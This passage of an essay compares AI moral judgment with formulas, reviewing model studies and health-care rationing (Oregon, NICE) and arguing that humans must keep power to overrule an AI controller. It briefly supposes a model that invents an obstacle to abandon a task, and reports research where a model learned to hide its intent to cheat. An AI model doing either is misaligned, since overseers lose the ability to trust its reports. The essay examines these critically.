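A model that prefers policy A to policy B may be applying a stable exchange rate between deaths and regional access, or it may be responding to the particular case as a wise person would. Its preference may also depend on how the question was worded. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from one answer, so they have to look at patterns across many answers.

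In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found signs of a hidden weighting in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented pairs in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each event. They then calculated the set of event scores that best predicted these choices.

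The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also had circular preferences, like those of the academic who traded his way back to his original post, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events. This is a more substantial result than the fact that any judge's choices maximize some function, because each event had a single score that had to fit comparisons with many other events.

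To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives in various countries. They found that a model's score for N lives was usually close to

a × ln(N) + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants calculated separately for each country. Two quantities are equivalent when their scores are equal. Suppose that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then equivalent to about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. That is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

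This is good evidence that models can have a weighting nobody chose, and that it can be a bad one. But the method could not have detected incomparable options. A model that ranked neither event above the other would still have to pick a letter, and if it picked each about half the time, it would look indifferent. The questions also contained little context, so they could not show whether the rates change with circumstances, as particularists would expect. The scores only partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option a little more than 60% of the time.

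### Principles that conflict

Developers often train models to follow written principles, which can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had AI models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had an AI model rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

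Some of this divergence was between developers. Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility more often, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Google's Gemini emotional depth. Random variation would not produce this pattern, so the models seem to have stable priorities that guide their answers when their principles leave a question open. These priorities could come from a crude weighting or from something more like a character, and counting how often each value appears in the answers cannot show which.

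Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the company's detailed published specification. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models under test. For 1.1% of requests in a random sample, all five models gave answers that a majority of the judges considered a breach or a doubtful case. The figure was 5.1% among requests on which the models had disagreed strongly. Sometimes no answer could comply. For example, if a user asks for risky information that might serve legitimate research, answering breaches a safety principle, and refusing breaches the principle of assuming good intentions. Any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers.

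Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples. These would probably help, though McDowell would expect that more would always be needed. Anthropic has tried a different approach. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the company had moved from listing principles for its models to explaining the reasons behind them, so that the models could use judgment. This is closer to how Graff thinks people learn, since someone who knows the point of a rule has some guidance in cases the rule does not cover. But the change is only evidence of what Anthropic wants from its models, and tests of their behaviour are needed to show whether it has succeeded.

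### The same dilemma in different words

A wise person ignores differences that do not matter. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether nine models do the same, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model three simulated jobs:

- A model that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
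- A model that provides technical support can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, who has already declined one because of the cost.
- A model that works for a financial company receives a question about how the company uses personal data. It knows the answer, but its instructions are to send a link to the privacy policy unless a direct answer is necessary.

The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that stated the same facts in different words. They also varied the stakes over five levels. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination of wording and stakes 100 times with each model. If a model responds only to what matters, it should act equally often under all five wordings. As the stakes rise, its likelihood of acting should also rise steadily, fall steadily, or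 stay the same.

The models usually responded to the stakes in an orderly way. On a scale where 1 means no reversals, only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension.

Wording also mattered a great deal. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording of at least one dilemma without changing the stakes shifted the rate of action by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Sonnet's largest shift was 99 points, so someone who tested it with only one of those two wordings would have concluded either that it almost always acts in that situation or that it almost never does.

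Libert and colleagues infer that none of these models has a coherent policy across all three jobs. The models respond to stakes in an orderly way, so their behaviour is not merely noise. Either a hidden weighting or real judgment could produce that response, but neither would explain why the wording makes such a difference. A transplant committee whose vote depended on how a clerk had phrased the agenda would not seem wise, even if it usually voted sensibly.

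A model could also do well on this test without being wise. In the financial dilemma, Claude Sonnet almost always answered the customer's question, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, usually sent the link. Both received high marks because the researchers deliberately took no position on which was right, so a one-line rule would have scored just as well. Claude Sonnet's consistency became a fault when the researchers changed the facts. It still gave the details after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. The researchers also deduct marks from a model that chooses each option about half the time, yet someone who considers the options incomparable could defend choosing either.

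van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, distinguished between kinds of rewording. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave original and altered versions to four models. Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's conventions, altered 24.3%. These rates are lower than the extreme swings in the simulated jobs, perhaps because Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios and reported the worst case for each model.

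The verdicts were unstable mostly in cases where people might waver too. When a model blamed the other person in the dispute, its verdict changed only 8.9% of the time, but verdicts that blamed both people or nobody were much less stable. Some rewordings may also add information. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. A sensible friend might also take that remark as a sign that he wasn't listening to her.

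No such explanation is available for another of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results. Moving identical instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on the original posts. When they changed how they asked for a verdict, models that write out lengthy reasoning before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

Developers can reduce this kind of inconsistency without improving a model's judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic literature. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were best, and was trained to write more like the winning arguments. Reversing the order of two options changed its choice in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But it remained almost as likely to side with whoever was telling the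 story. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it agreed with both narrators 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. It also became slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. Its style clearly changed, with far more uses of "must" and "should".

### Stated reasons and real ones

Because a model can reach a sensible verdict for bad reasons, some researchers grade the reasoning instead. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require a model to consider a particular person's interests, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. Fourteen models then answered half of the dilemmas, and an AI judge checked the reasoning each model produced before its answer. For some models, only a summary of this reasoning was available.

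On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying what matters, and 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. A model's skill in mathematics or programming did not predict how well it did.

These figures suggest that the models miss a good deal, but the test favours explicit reasoning. In several model families, the largest model did worse than a smaller one, and the researchers suspect that small models write down steps that large ones leave implicit. McDowell's virtuous woman, who sees at once that her friend needs her, might also score poorly. The criteria therefore measure explicit deliberation, which is only part of practical wisdom. They also cannot show whether the considerations a model wrote down determined its choice.

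A model's explanations could also be misleading. A model with ethical doubts about a programming task, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, might abandon a working solution, invent an obstacle and report that it could not finish. Its developers might notice only that it does worse on such tasks than on similar ones that raise no doubts.

This would resemble judgment in one respect, because the model would be treating similar tasks differently according to their moral significance. An open refusal might even be right. But an invented obstacle cannot be the real reason for stopping, and a wise person with a serious objection would normally state it.

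Training can also widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating. If developers rewarded models for satisfying criteria like those in *MoReBench*, the written reasoning could similarly improve without any change in the models' decisions.

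People also misreport their reasons, often without realizing it. But a model's stated reasons are easier to check than a person's, because researchers can give the model the same case hundreds of times with one feature changed.

### A test without an answer key

Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for preferring policy A to policy B, but researchers could still learn a lot by presenting many variants of the choice and letting the model answer that neither policy is better. The table shows what to expect from a model that applies one fixed exchange rate, one that answers erratically, and one that exercises judgment.

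| Change to the choice | Fixed exchange rate | Noise | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, reworded or in reverse order | Same answer | Answer may change | Same answer |
| B leads to fewer and fewer deaths | Switches to B at one point, if at all | No steady pattern | Moves towards B, if at all |
| The gap under A now results from favouritism | Same answer | Answer may change | Answer may change, and does so in similar cases |
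| A becomes A+ after the answer "neither is better" | Chooses A+ | Unpredictable | May still answer "neither" |

The favouritism variant is the most informative because even a rule that accepts every rate from 1 to 4 deaths per point, which could pass the other three tests, would ignore the cause of the gap. A designer could add favouritism to the rule, so researchers would also need to introduce relevant features that nobody had listed beforehand.

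The researchers could then use the technique Dawes described to build a formula that imitates the model's answers. Where a weighted sum of deaths and access predicts those answers, there is no need to credit the model with anything more. Where the formula fails, they could repeat the case in several wordings to see whether the deviation disappears, in which case it was probably noise. If it persists, they could prompt the model for a reason, remove the feature it cites, and test the case again. For example, if the model's stated reason for choosing B is that officials had favoured the capital, but it chooses B just as often in an otherwise identical case without favouritism, then favouritism was not the reason.

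Someone still has to decide which changes are relevant. This is partly a moral question, but people may agree on it more easily than on the verdict. To check the criteria in *MoReBench*, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets received almost identical average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. A panel divided between A and B might similarly agree that the cause of the gap is relevant and that the order of the options is not.

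An experienced transplant committee should take the same test, because its results would show how much inconsistency to expect from people who do this work well. Perfect consistency would be too strict a standard for a model, since federal judges and software developers fall well short of it.

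## Whether one AI controller could judge for a civilization

If an AI system passed all these tests and judged single cases as well as the best transplant committee, a government might want it to judge every case. Public officials already decide for far more people than they can meet, so the theory of public office and the history of health services offer some evidence about what changes when one judge serves a whole population.

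### Judgment in public office

Aristotle's main idea on the subject is equity, which he discusses in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is always correct. A legislator therefore writes what is right for most cases, knowing it will be wrong for some. Aristotle blames neither the legislator nor the law for this, because human actions vary too much for any law to fit them all. When an exceptional case arises, someone should decide it as the legislator would have if he had been present. Aristotle compares such decisions to the lead ruler that some Greek builders bent to fit the outline of each stone.

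The score for ranking liver patients would need this kind of correction if one hospital acquired a machine that kept livers healthy on long journeys. An equitable official would deduct fewer points from that hospital's patients for distance, because the score's designer would have done so if she had known about the machine.

Aristotle's judge corrects a law that somebody else made, and the legislator's purpose limits how far she can depart from it. An AI controller would be both legislator and judge. Because a copy of it could work in every hospital, the legislator would always be present and could decide each case without general laws. Whether it should do so depends on why people want laws.

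Nussbaum takes up that question when she extends Aristotelian perception from private choices to public ones. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire had objected that perception is not explicit enough for public life. She replies that Aristotle also wanted written rules, because officials lack the time to look closely at everything, self-interest can distort their judgment, and some reason too badly to be trusted. But he regarded rules as a substitute for good judgment where it is missing, not as the ideal.

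An AI controller with enough copies would have time to look closely at every case, which would remove one of Aristotle's reasons for written rules. The other two would stop applying only if the controller were honest and competent and citizens could tell that it was.

Nussbaum's models of good public judgment are the leaders of democratic Athens, who improvised where Spartans followed inflexible rules, and the modern judge, who combines statutes and precedents with her own understanding of a case. She fears that leaders who rely too heavily on technical analysis will see numbers and dots instead of men and women, and she thinks this happened in the political decisions that led to the Vietnam War.

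In both models, many people judge. Athenian citizens took turns governing, and a judge works with precedents that other judges set. Nussbaum also holds that exercising practical wisdom is valuable in itself, even when it does not change what a person does. Broadie (1991) similarly argues in *Ethics with Aristotle* that nobody can get the full benefit of practical wisdom from someone else, because a person who lacks it is incomplete as a human being. If they are right, a controller that made every public decision perfectly would still deprive its citizens of something valuable. The loss would be small for patients, who now have little say in how a committee ranks them, and larger for committee members, jurors and voters.

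Favoring judgment over formula therefore does not automatically mean handing every decision to whoever judges best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McNaughton thinks particularism can explain why people might reasonably be suspicious of the very idea of a moral expert.

### What a ruler needs to know

Broadie denies that an ordinary wise person needs an explicit picture of the good life, which she calls a "Grand End". But in her view, as Jagannathan explains it, a statesman has a more general kind of practical wisdom than a private citizen. This is plausible, since a generous woman can rely on knowing her friend when she chooses a present, but someone designing a health service for millions of strangers needs an account of what the service is for.

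Jagannathan thinks the distinction has little basis in Aristotle's text. Aristotle never suggests that listeners who want to live well have no interest in improving their cities, and the sharp line between private and public life is modern. Jagannathan also argues that general knowledge helps private people when their experience is not enough. In one example, Marta plans to have a book rebound as a present for Luis and finds that it is impossible. If she understands what generosity is for, she may see that insisting on a perfect present would be self-regarding, and send the book as it is. She uses her general understanding as a standard for comparing her options, without deducing what to do from a definition of the good life.

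The dispute is about private citizens, and neither side doubts that rulers need general knowledge. Inglis (2014), in *Philosophical Virtue*, defends the Grand End against Broadie and holds that Aristotle's lawmakers must start from a clear and articulate conception of human happiness. An AI controller would therefore need such a conception even if Broadie is right that most wise people do without one. It would also face more unfamiliar situations than any human official, and Jagannathan thinks general knowledge matters most in those situations. A member of a transplant committee might not have to explain her judgment beyond saying that she saw what a case required, but citizens could reasonably expect a ruler to state its conception of the good and to say how many deaths it would accept for a fairer distribution of livers.

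### Oregon's formula

Oregon tried to set priorities of this kind for health care. The plan grew out of a controversy over a boy who needed a transplant. The state had chosen to pay for the care of more than 1,200 pregnant women instead of such operations, and his family was trying to raise $100,000. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the publicity made people more willing to ask whether there was a wiser way to choose.

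*A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* is an insiders' account by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the state's plan. In 1989 the legislature created a commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four members who represented purchasers and consumers of care. The commission was to rank health services from most to least important. The legislature would then decide how far down the list Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay, but it could not change the order. The aim was to save money by dropping the least important treatments, without dropping people from the programme.

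The commissioners consulted hundreds of specialists about thousands of pairs of conditions and treatments, because published studies covered too few of those pairs. They held 12 public hearings and about 50 discussion groups. They also surveyed 1,001 residents about how much a person's health is affected by problems such as hearing loss and shortness of breath.

They then ranked each treatment by its cost for every unit of health it produced:

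cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

Quality of life is scored from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The formula's denominator is therefore in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Treatments with lower results rank higher on the list.

In 1990 the commission released a draft that ranked correcting crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above treatments for very serious conditions, and capping a tooth above surgery for appendicitis. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the ranking conflicted substantially with the judgment of every commissioner. The commission withdrew the draft after widespread criticism.

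Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for four years, which is 0.4 QALYs at $100 each. Suppose removing an inflamed appendix costs $5,000 and gives a patient 40 years in full health that she would otherwise have lost, which is 40 QALYs at $125 each. The tooth cap ranks first, although the patient with appendicitis may die without the operation. If the only aim is to produce as many QALYs as possible, this order is right, because $5,000 buys either 125 tooth caps, which produce 50 QALYs, or one operation, which produces 40.

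DiPrete and Coffman conclude that such a formula can measure how much it costs to treat a condition but not how important treatment is. That is not quite accurate, since the improvement in quality of life is itself a measure of importance. The commissioners seem to have rejected the assumption that small benefits to 125 people can outweigh one person's life. Errors in the data may also have produced some of the strange results, because most of the figures were specialists' estimates.

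The episode supports McDowell's claim that people who apply a code mechanically will meet cases where the result strikes them as wrong. The commissioners all recognised that the formula's ranking was unacceptable, even though they had no better formula. Their agreement is some evidence that they were right, but they could also have shared a bias, because people generally respond more strongly to a patient in mortal danger than to small benefits spread over many others.

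### Reordering the list by hand

The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what it had learned about the public's values. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery from an acute illness came first, then maternity care. Treatments that barely improve quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost. They then moved individual items "by hand" wherever the result still seemed wrong. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that they adjusted over 70% of the items. The 1991 list, which had 709 items and put the treatment of bacterial pneumonia first, therefore largely reflected their judgment.

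Federal lawyers objected that the survey might have brought prejudice against people with disabilities into the ranking, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. The federal government wanted the commission to use only two factors it considered objective, namely whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners denied any bias but agreed to remove the survey results. Since they could no longer use most measures of health outcomes, they had to rely more on their own collective judgment, so the demand for objectivity increased their discretion. The lawyers' worry was reasonable, because people who have never lived with a disability may underestimate how good such a life can be. But commissioners can share that prejudice, and it is harder to detect in adjustments made by hand than in a published survey.

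In 2006 the commission completed a new formula, and the state began using it in 2008. The formula has nine categories, each with a weight from 1 to 100. The commissioners rate each treatment on several measures, such as its effects on healthy life, suffering and people other than the patient. They add these ratings, then multiply the sum by the category weight, by the treatment's effectiveness, and by the share of patients who need medical care for the condition. They use cost only to break ties.

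| | Schizophrenia | Mild sprain |
|---|---|---|
| Category weight | 75 | 5 |
| Sum of impact ratings | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 2 |
| Share needing care | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total score | 3,600 | 2 |

The commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of items under this formula. Dawes, who thought experts are better at choosing what to measure than at combining the measurements, would have found this encouraging. After many years of ranking treatments, the commissioners could write a rule they seldom wanted to correct. McDowell could point to the corrections they still made. The low figure shows that the formula usually agreed with the commissioners, but not that either ranked treatments correctly.

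The exact order also mattered less than the controversy suggests. DiPrete and Coffman expected that, with the same funding, the new list would leave almost the same treatments unfunded as the old one. A change in rank affects patients only if it moves a treatment across the funding line. The Independence Institute, a think tank critical of the plan, complained that abortion ranked 41st and treatment for ectopic pregnancy 43rd, but both would be covered with a funding line anywhere near 566, where it stood in 2002. Its more serious complaint is that interest groups had spent years reordering the list to suit their priorities. Adjustments by hand give lobbyists an obvious target, although they could also lobby over a category's weight.

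DiPrete and Coffman credit the list with making coverage decisions more explicit and accountable. The list saved less than its supporters had hoped, because the funded treatments cost about 90% as much as the whole list would have. The federal government was also reluctant to let Oregon move the funding line when money ran short, so the state again had to restrict who was eligible. Oregon therefore never fully tested whether people would accept the list as the main way to ration care.

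### A threshold with discretion

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, also uses cost per QALY, but it assesses treatments one at a time rather than ranking them all. For many years it normally approved a treatment that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and its committees needed increasingly good reasons to approve one that cost more, especially above £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced that these thresholds would rise to £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicine prices.

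NICE's committees can consider weak evidence and benefits that QALYs miss. Since 2022 they have also given severe illness extra weight by multiplying a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 or, for the most severe conditions, 1.7. With the larger multiplier, a drug that costs £40,000 per QALY counts as costing about £23,500, which is below the new range. The multipliers partly solve the problem that Oregon's commissioners solved by hand. The rule settles most of the question, and the committee's judgment matters most near the threshold.

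People chose to value a QALY at £25,000, and the latest change came from a trade negotiation. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends. If that is still roughly right, other patients lose more than two QALYs when the service spends £35,000 on a drug that produces one. The patients who want the drug can describe their illness to the committee, but nobody knows in advance who will lose care to pay for it.

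This is a difficulty for Nussbaum's model of public judgment, because close attention to the people in a case can mislead an official whose decision also affects people outside it. An AI controller might do better here than a human committee, because it could study the records of everyone who would gain or lose. The figures from Britain and Oregon, like Tengs and Graham's work on inconsistent spending, therefore support coordination but do not yet support having a single judge.

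### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central authority can collect it. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise travel half empty. Statistics omit such knowledge because their compilers must group slightly different things together.

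In his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German foresters in the late eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott contrasts such planning with the practical skill that people acquire through long experience of one place, such as the skill of the local pilots who usually take over from the captains of large ships near a harbour.

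Hayek and Scott described officials who knew places only through reports. An AI controller could put a copy of itself in every hospital to read complete medical records and talk to each patient. No one would have to reduce this information to statistics before it reached a decision-maker. This greatly weakens the objection, but three problems remain.

People may withhold information from the controller or distort it. A nurse might tell a colleague that a patient has started drinking again, but say nothing to the system that decides whether he gets a liver. His doctor has a reason to describe him as sicker than he is. These problems arise with any powerful official, and they get worse when every listener is a copy of the same authority.

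Copies also have to coordinate. Hayek recognised that a person on the spot needs more than local knowledge to decide well, because her choice affects everyone else. In markets, prices supply some of the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. The copy in a mountain hospital may understand its patient perfectly, but it also has to know who else could use the same liver. Copies could exchange complete records, but a million cases form about 500 billion pairs, so they could not compare every patient closely with every other.

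The controller's copies might instead share an exchange rate, such as a maximum number of deaths to accept for each point by which the access gap narrows. Each copy could then use its local knowledge to predict what a decision would do, while the shared rate kept the copies from wasting lives through inconsistent choices. But a shared rate is a weighting rule, so the controller would use judgment to gather and interpret information and a formula to settle conflicts between goods.

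Finally, Scott's harbour pilot had to learn his skill. A copy of the AI would have to do the same by working in one place for a long time, and as it learned, it would become different from copies elsewhere.

### Identical copies and different ones

If the copies stay identical, they will make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a new type of case that any competent judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding. The table compares independent committees, identical copies, and a panel of three different AI models that decides by majority vote in every hospital. It assumes that the three models' mistakes are independent and that there is a right answer.

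| Who decides | Average number of hospitals that get it wrong | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent committees | 50 | Between about 36 and 64 hospitals get it wrong |
| 1,000 identical copies | 50 | No hospital gets it wrong, but there is a 5% chance that all of them do |
| The same panel of three models everywhere | About 7 | No hospital gets it wrong, but there is a 0.7% chance that all of them do |

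The first two arrangements produce the same number of mistakes on average, but the mistakes have different consequences. When a committee wrongly refuses a patient, she can ask another hospital, and the chance that two independent committees both make the mistake is 1 in 400. An identical copy would only repeat the first one's mistake. Mistakes are also easier to notice when hospitals differ, because someone can ask why one hospital refuses patients whom most others accept.

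The best reply is that a shared mistake is easier to correct. Once someone finds it, engineers can change every copy in a day, whereas 1,000 committees would each have to learn to avoid it. This advantage applies only to mistakes that someone finds. A panel of different models reduces the number of mistakes, though probably by less than the table suggests, since models trained on similar data are likely to get some of the same cases wrong.

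Uniformity has another drawback when there is no right answer. If policies A and B are on a par, as Chang believes some options are, one region could reasonably commit itself to saving more lives and another to more equal access. Identical copies of the AI would impose the same choice on both regions.

Letting the copies differ creates the opposite problem, unequal treatment. A patient who is denied a donor liver because she lives near one copy and not another could object, as offenders can when judges differ. A defender could answer that Aristotle's equity requires different decisions in different circumstances. That is a good answer if the patients' situations differ, but not if the copies decide differently only because they learned different things.

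With AI, people could find out which it was. They could have the mountain copy and the capital's copy judge each other's patients, giving each the complete file, including everything relevant about local conditions. If the two copies then agreed about both patients, the difference was in the cases. Human committees can exchange files too, but not for thousands of cases a day.

Even identical copies might not treat people equally. Libert and colleagues found that rewording the same facts could greatly change how often a model acted. The copies could therefore make different decisions for two patients with the same illness because their doctors write differently. A controller would need to overcome this weakness before it could offer the consistency that makes a single judge attractive.

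### Predicting and contesting decisions

Brad Hooker objects to particularism partly because people need to know what to expect from one another. Suppose a farmer asks a neighbour to help with her harvest today and promises to help with his next month. He has more assurance that she will help if she believes a promise always gives her some reason to keep it than if she believes a promise may count for nothing in circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

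A particularist can reply that we often predict what sensible friends will do without knowing any rule they follow. But we can do this because we know them well and share much of their outlook. Citizens could not assume they shared an AI controller's outlook, and they would depend on it for far more than a harvest. An Oregonian who disliked the state's list could still look up whether it covered her treatment.

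The controller could publish its reasons in each case, as courts do. Lawyers predict court decisions fairly well from earlier judgments, even when no statute settles the matter. Reading every judgment would be impractical, since a million one-page judgments would take about nine years to read at 300 a day. But a citizen could describe her situation and ask the controller what it would decide before she moved house, signed a contract or agreed to an operation. Such advance answers, which courts rarely give, might make careful judgment more predictable than a complicated statute.

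The scheme works only if the controller gives the same answer when the real case arrives. It can also be manipulated. A rich applicant could submit a thousand descriptions of his situation and use whichever produced the best answer, while an honest person who described hers once might do worse. A published reason helps people predict decisions only if it is the reason that determined the decision.

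People may be able to predict a decision without being able to contest it. Dobbe and colleagues mention Phoenix residents who complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a test of self-driving cars. More reliable driving would not have answered that complaint. Dobbe and colleagues also note that several American cities have banned their own agencies from using face recognition. The cities could do this because the companies that sold the technology did not have the final say.

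Oregon's commissioners also had to answer to others. Public criticism made them withdraw their first ranking, and the federal government made them change the method behind the next. An AI controller could hear objections and reverse itself when someone pointed out a fact it had missed. But if it had the final say, nobody could overrule it when its judgment was at fault. A second copy could help catch oversights on appeal, but it would share the first copy's view of what matters. Publishing reasons therefore meets the demand for predictability much better than the demand for contestability.

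### Learning without a second civilization

Aristotle says little about how people develop practical wisdom. Broadie thinks they learn it partly by hearing someone explain why another person's choice was good or bad, and by seeing what their own choices failed to take into account. A controller that makes all the important choices itself has fewer opportunities to learn in either way.

The effects of a single AI controller's policies would also be harder to measure. Suppose the controller adopts policy B nationwide and deaths among liver patients fall over the next ten years. The policy might have caused the fall, or surgeons might have become more skilful. If one region had kept policy A, its death rate would help show which explanation was right.

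A controller could learn a great deal without a second civilization if it created such comparisons itself, by introducing B only in regions chosen by lot. In 2008, for example, Oregon had more people seeking places in one of its Medicaid programmes than it could take, so it held a lottery. Economists later compared those who won the chance to apply with those who lost. After about two years, insurance had reduced depression and financial strain but had not clearly improved blood pressure or cholesterol.

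Some choices cannot be divided in this way. A country cannot release a dangerous technology in half its regions and learn what would have happened if nobody had released it. A controller also cannot find out by trial whether people would be better off without it, unless it gives up control somewhere. It might use simulations, but these are only as good as their assumptions. The simulator of the American transplant system got the numbers wrong even though it drew on years of detailed records.

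A controller would also change the evidence it later learned from. DiPrete and Coffman report that Oregon's doctors adapted their practice to the treatments on the list. If the commission had later studied those doctors' habits to find out which treatments mattered, it would partly have been studying the effects of its own earlier decisions. Similarly, a controller that never gave livers to a certain kind of patient would never learn that it had underestimated how well those patients would do.

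Values can change too. People who have lived under policy B for 30 years may come to regard the additional deaths as a normal consequence of fairness, so their approval would be poor evidence that the controller had chosen well. Human governments also influence their citizens' values, but people can compare their own country with others, and foreigners can criticise it. No such outsiders would remain if one controller governed everyone. The controller could preserve records of what people thought before it took power, but these would not cover choices that had not yet arisen. It could also stop learning, to avoid reinforcing its own mistakes, but it would then be frozen in the way Spizzirri fears.

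A second civilization would let people see what it is like to live under each policy. That would not prove that A or B was right, but it would be a kind of evidence about how the two goods compare, and it would matter most for choices that a formula cannot settle.

### Which difficulties a formula would share

These difficulties have different causes, which three imagined cases can help separate. A village doctor judges alone for a small number of people. Thousands of independent committees share the work of judging for a large population. A formula that nobody may overrule decides for everyone without exercising judgment.

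| Difficulty | Main cause | Would a formula with the final say share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge does not reach the judge | Scale | Yes, and more severely, since it uses only the facts on its list |
| One mistake recurs everywhere | A single judge | Yes |
| Like cases receive different decisions | Scale, if it requires judges who differ | No, if officials record the facts in the same way |
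| People cannot predict decisions | Case-by-case judgment | Much less |
| Nobody can overrule the judge | A single judge | Yes |
| There is nothing to compare results with | A single judge | Yes |

Only predictability and equal treatment clearly favour a formula over an AI that judges well, and publishing reasons and exchanging files would reduce the formula's advantage on both. Scale is the difficulty that AI is best placed to overcome, because copies can attend to more cases than any human official could. Having a single judge creates much the same problems whether that judge is wise or follows a formula. Better judgment would make mistakes rarer, but it would not give anyone a way to notice or reverse the rest. Some people or institutions would have to keep the ability to judge independently and the authority to overrule the controller, which would then no longer have the final say.
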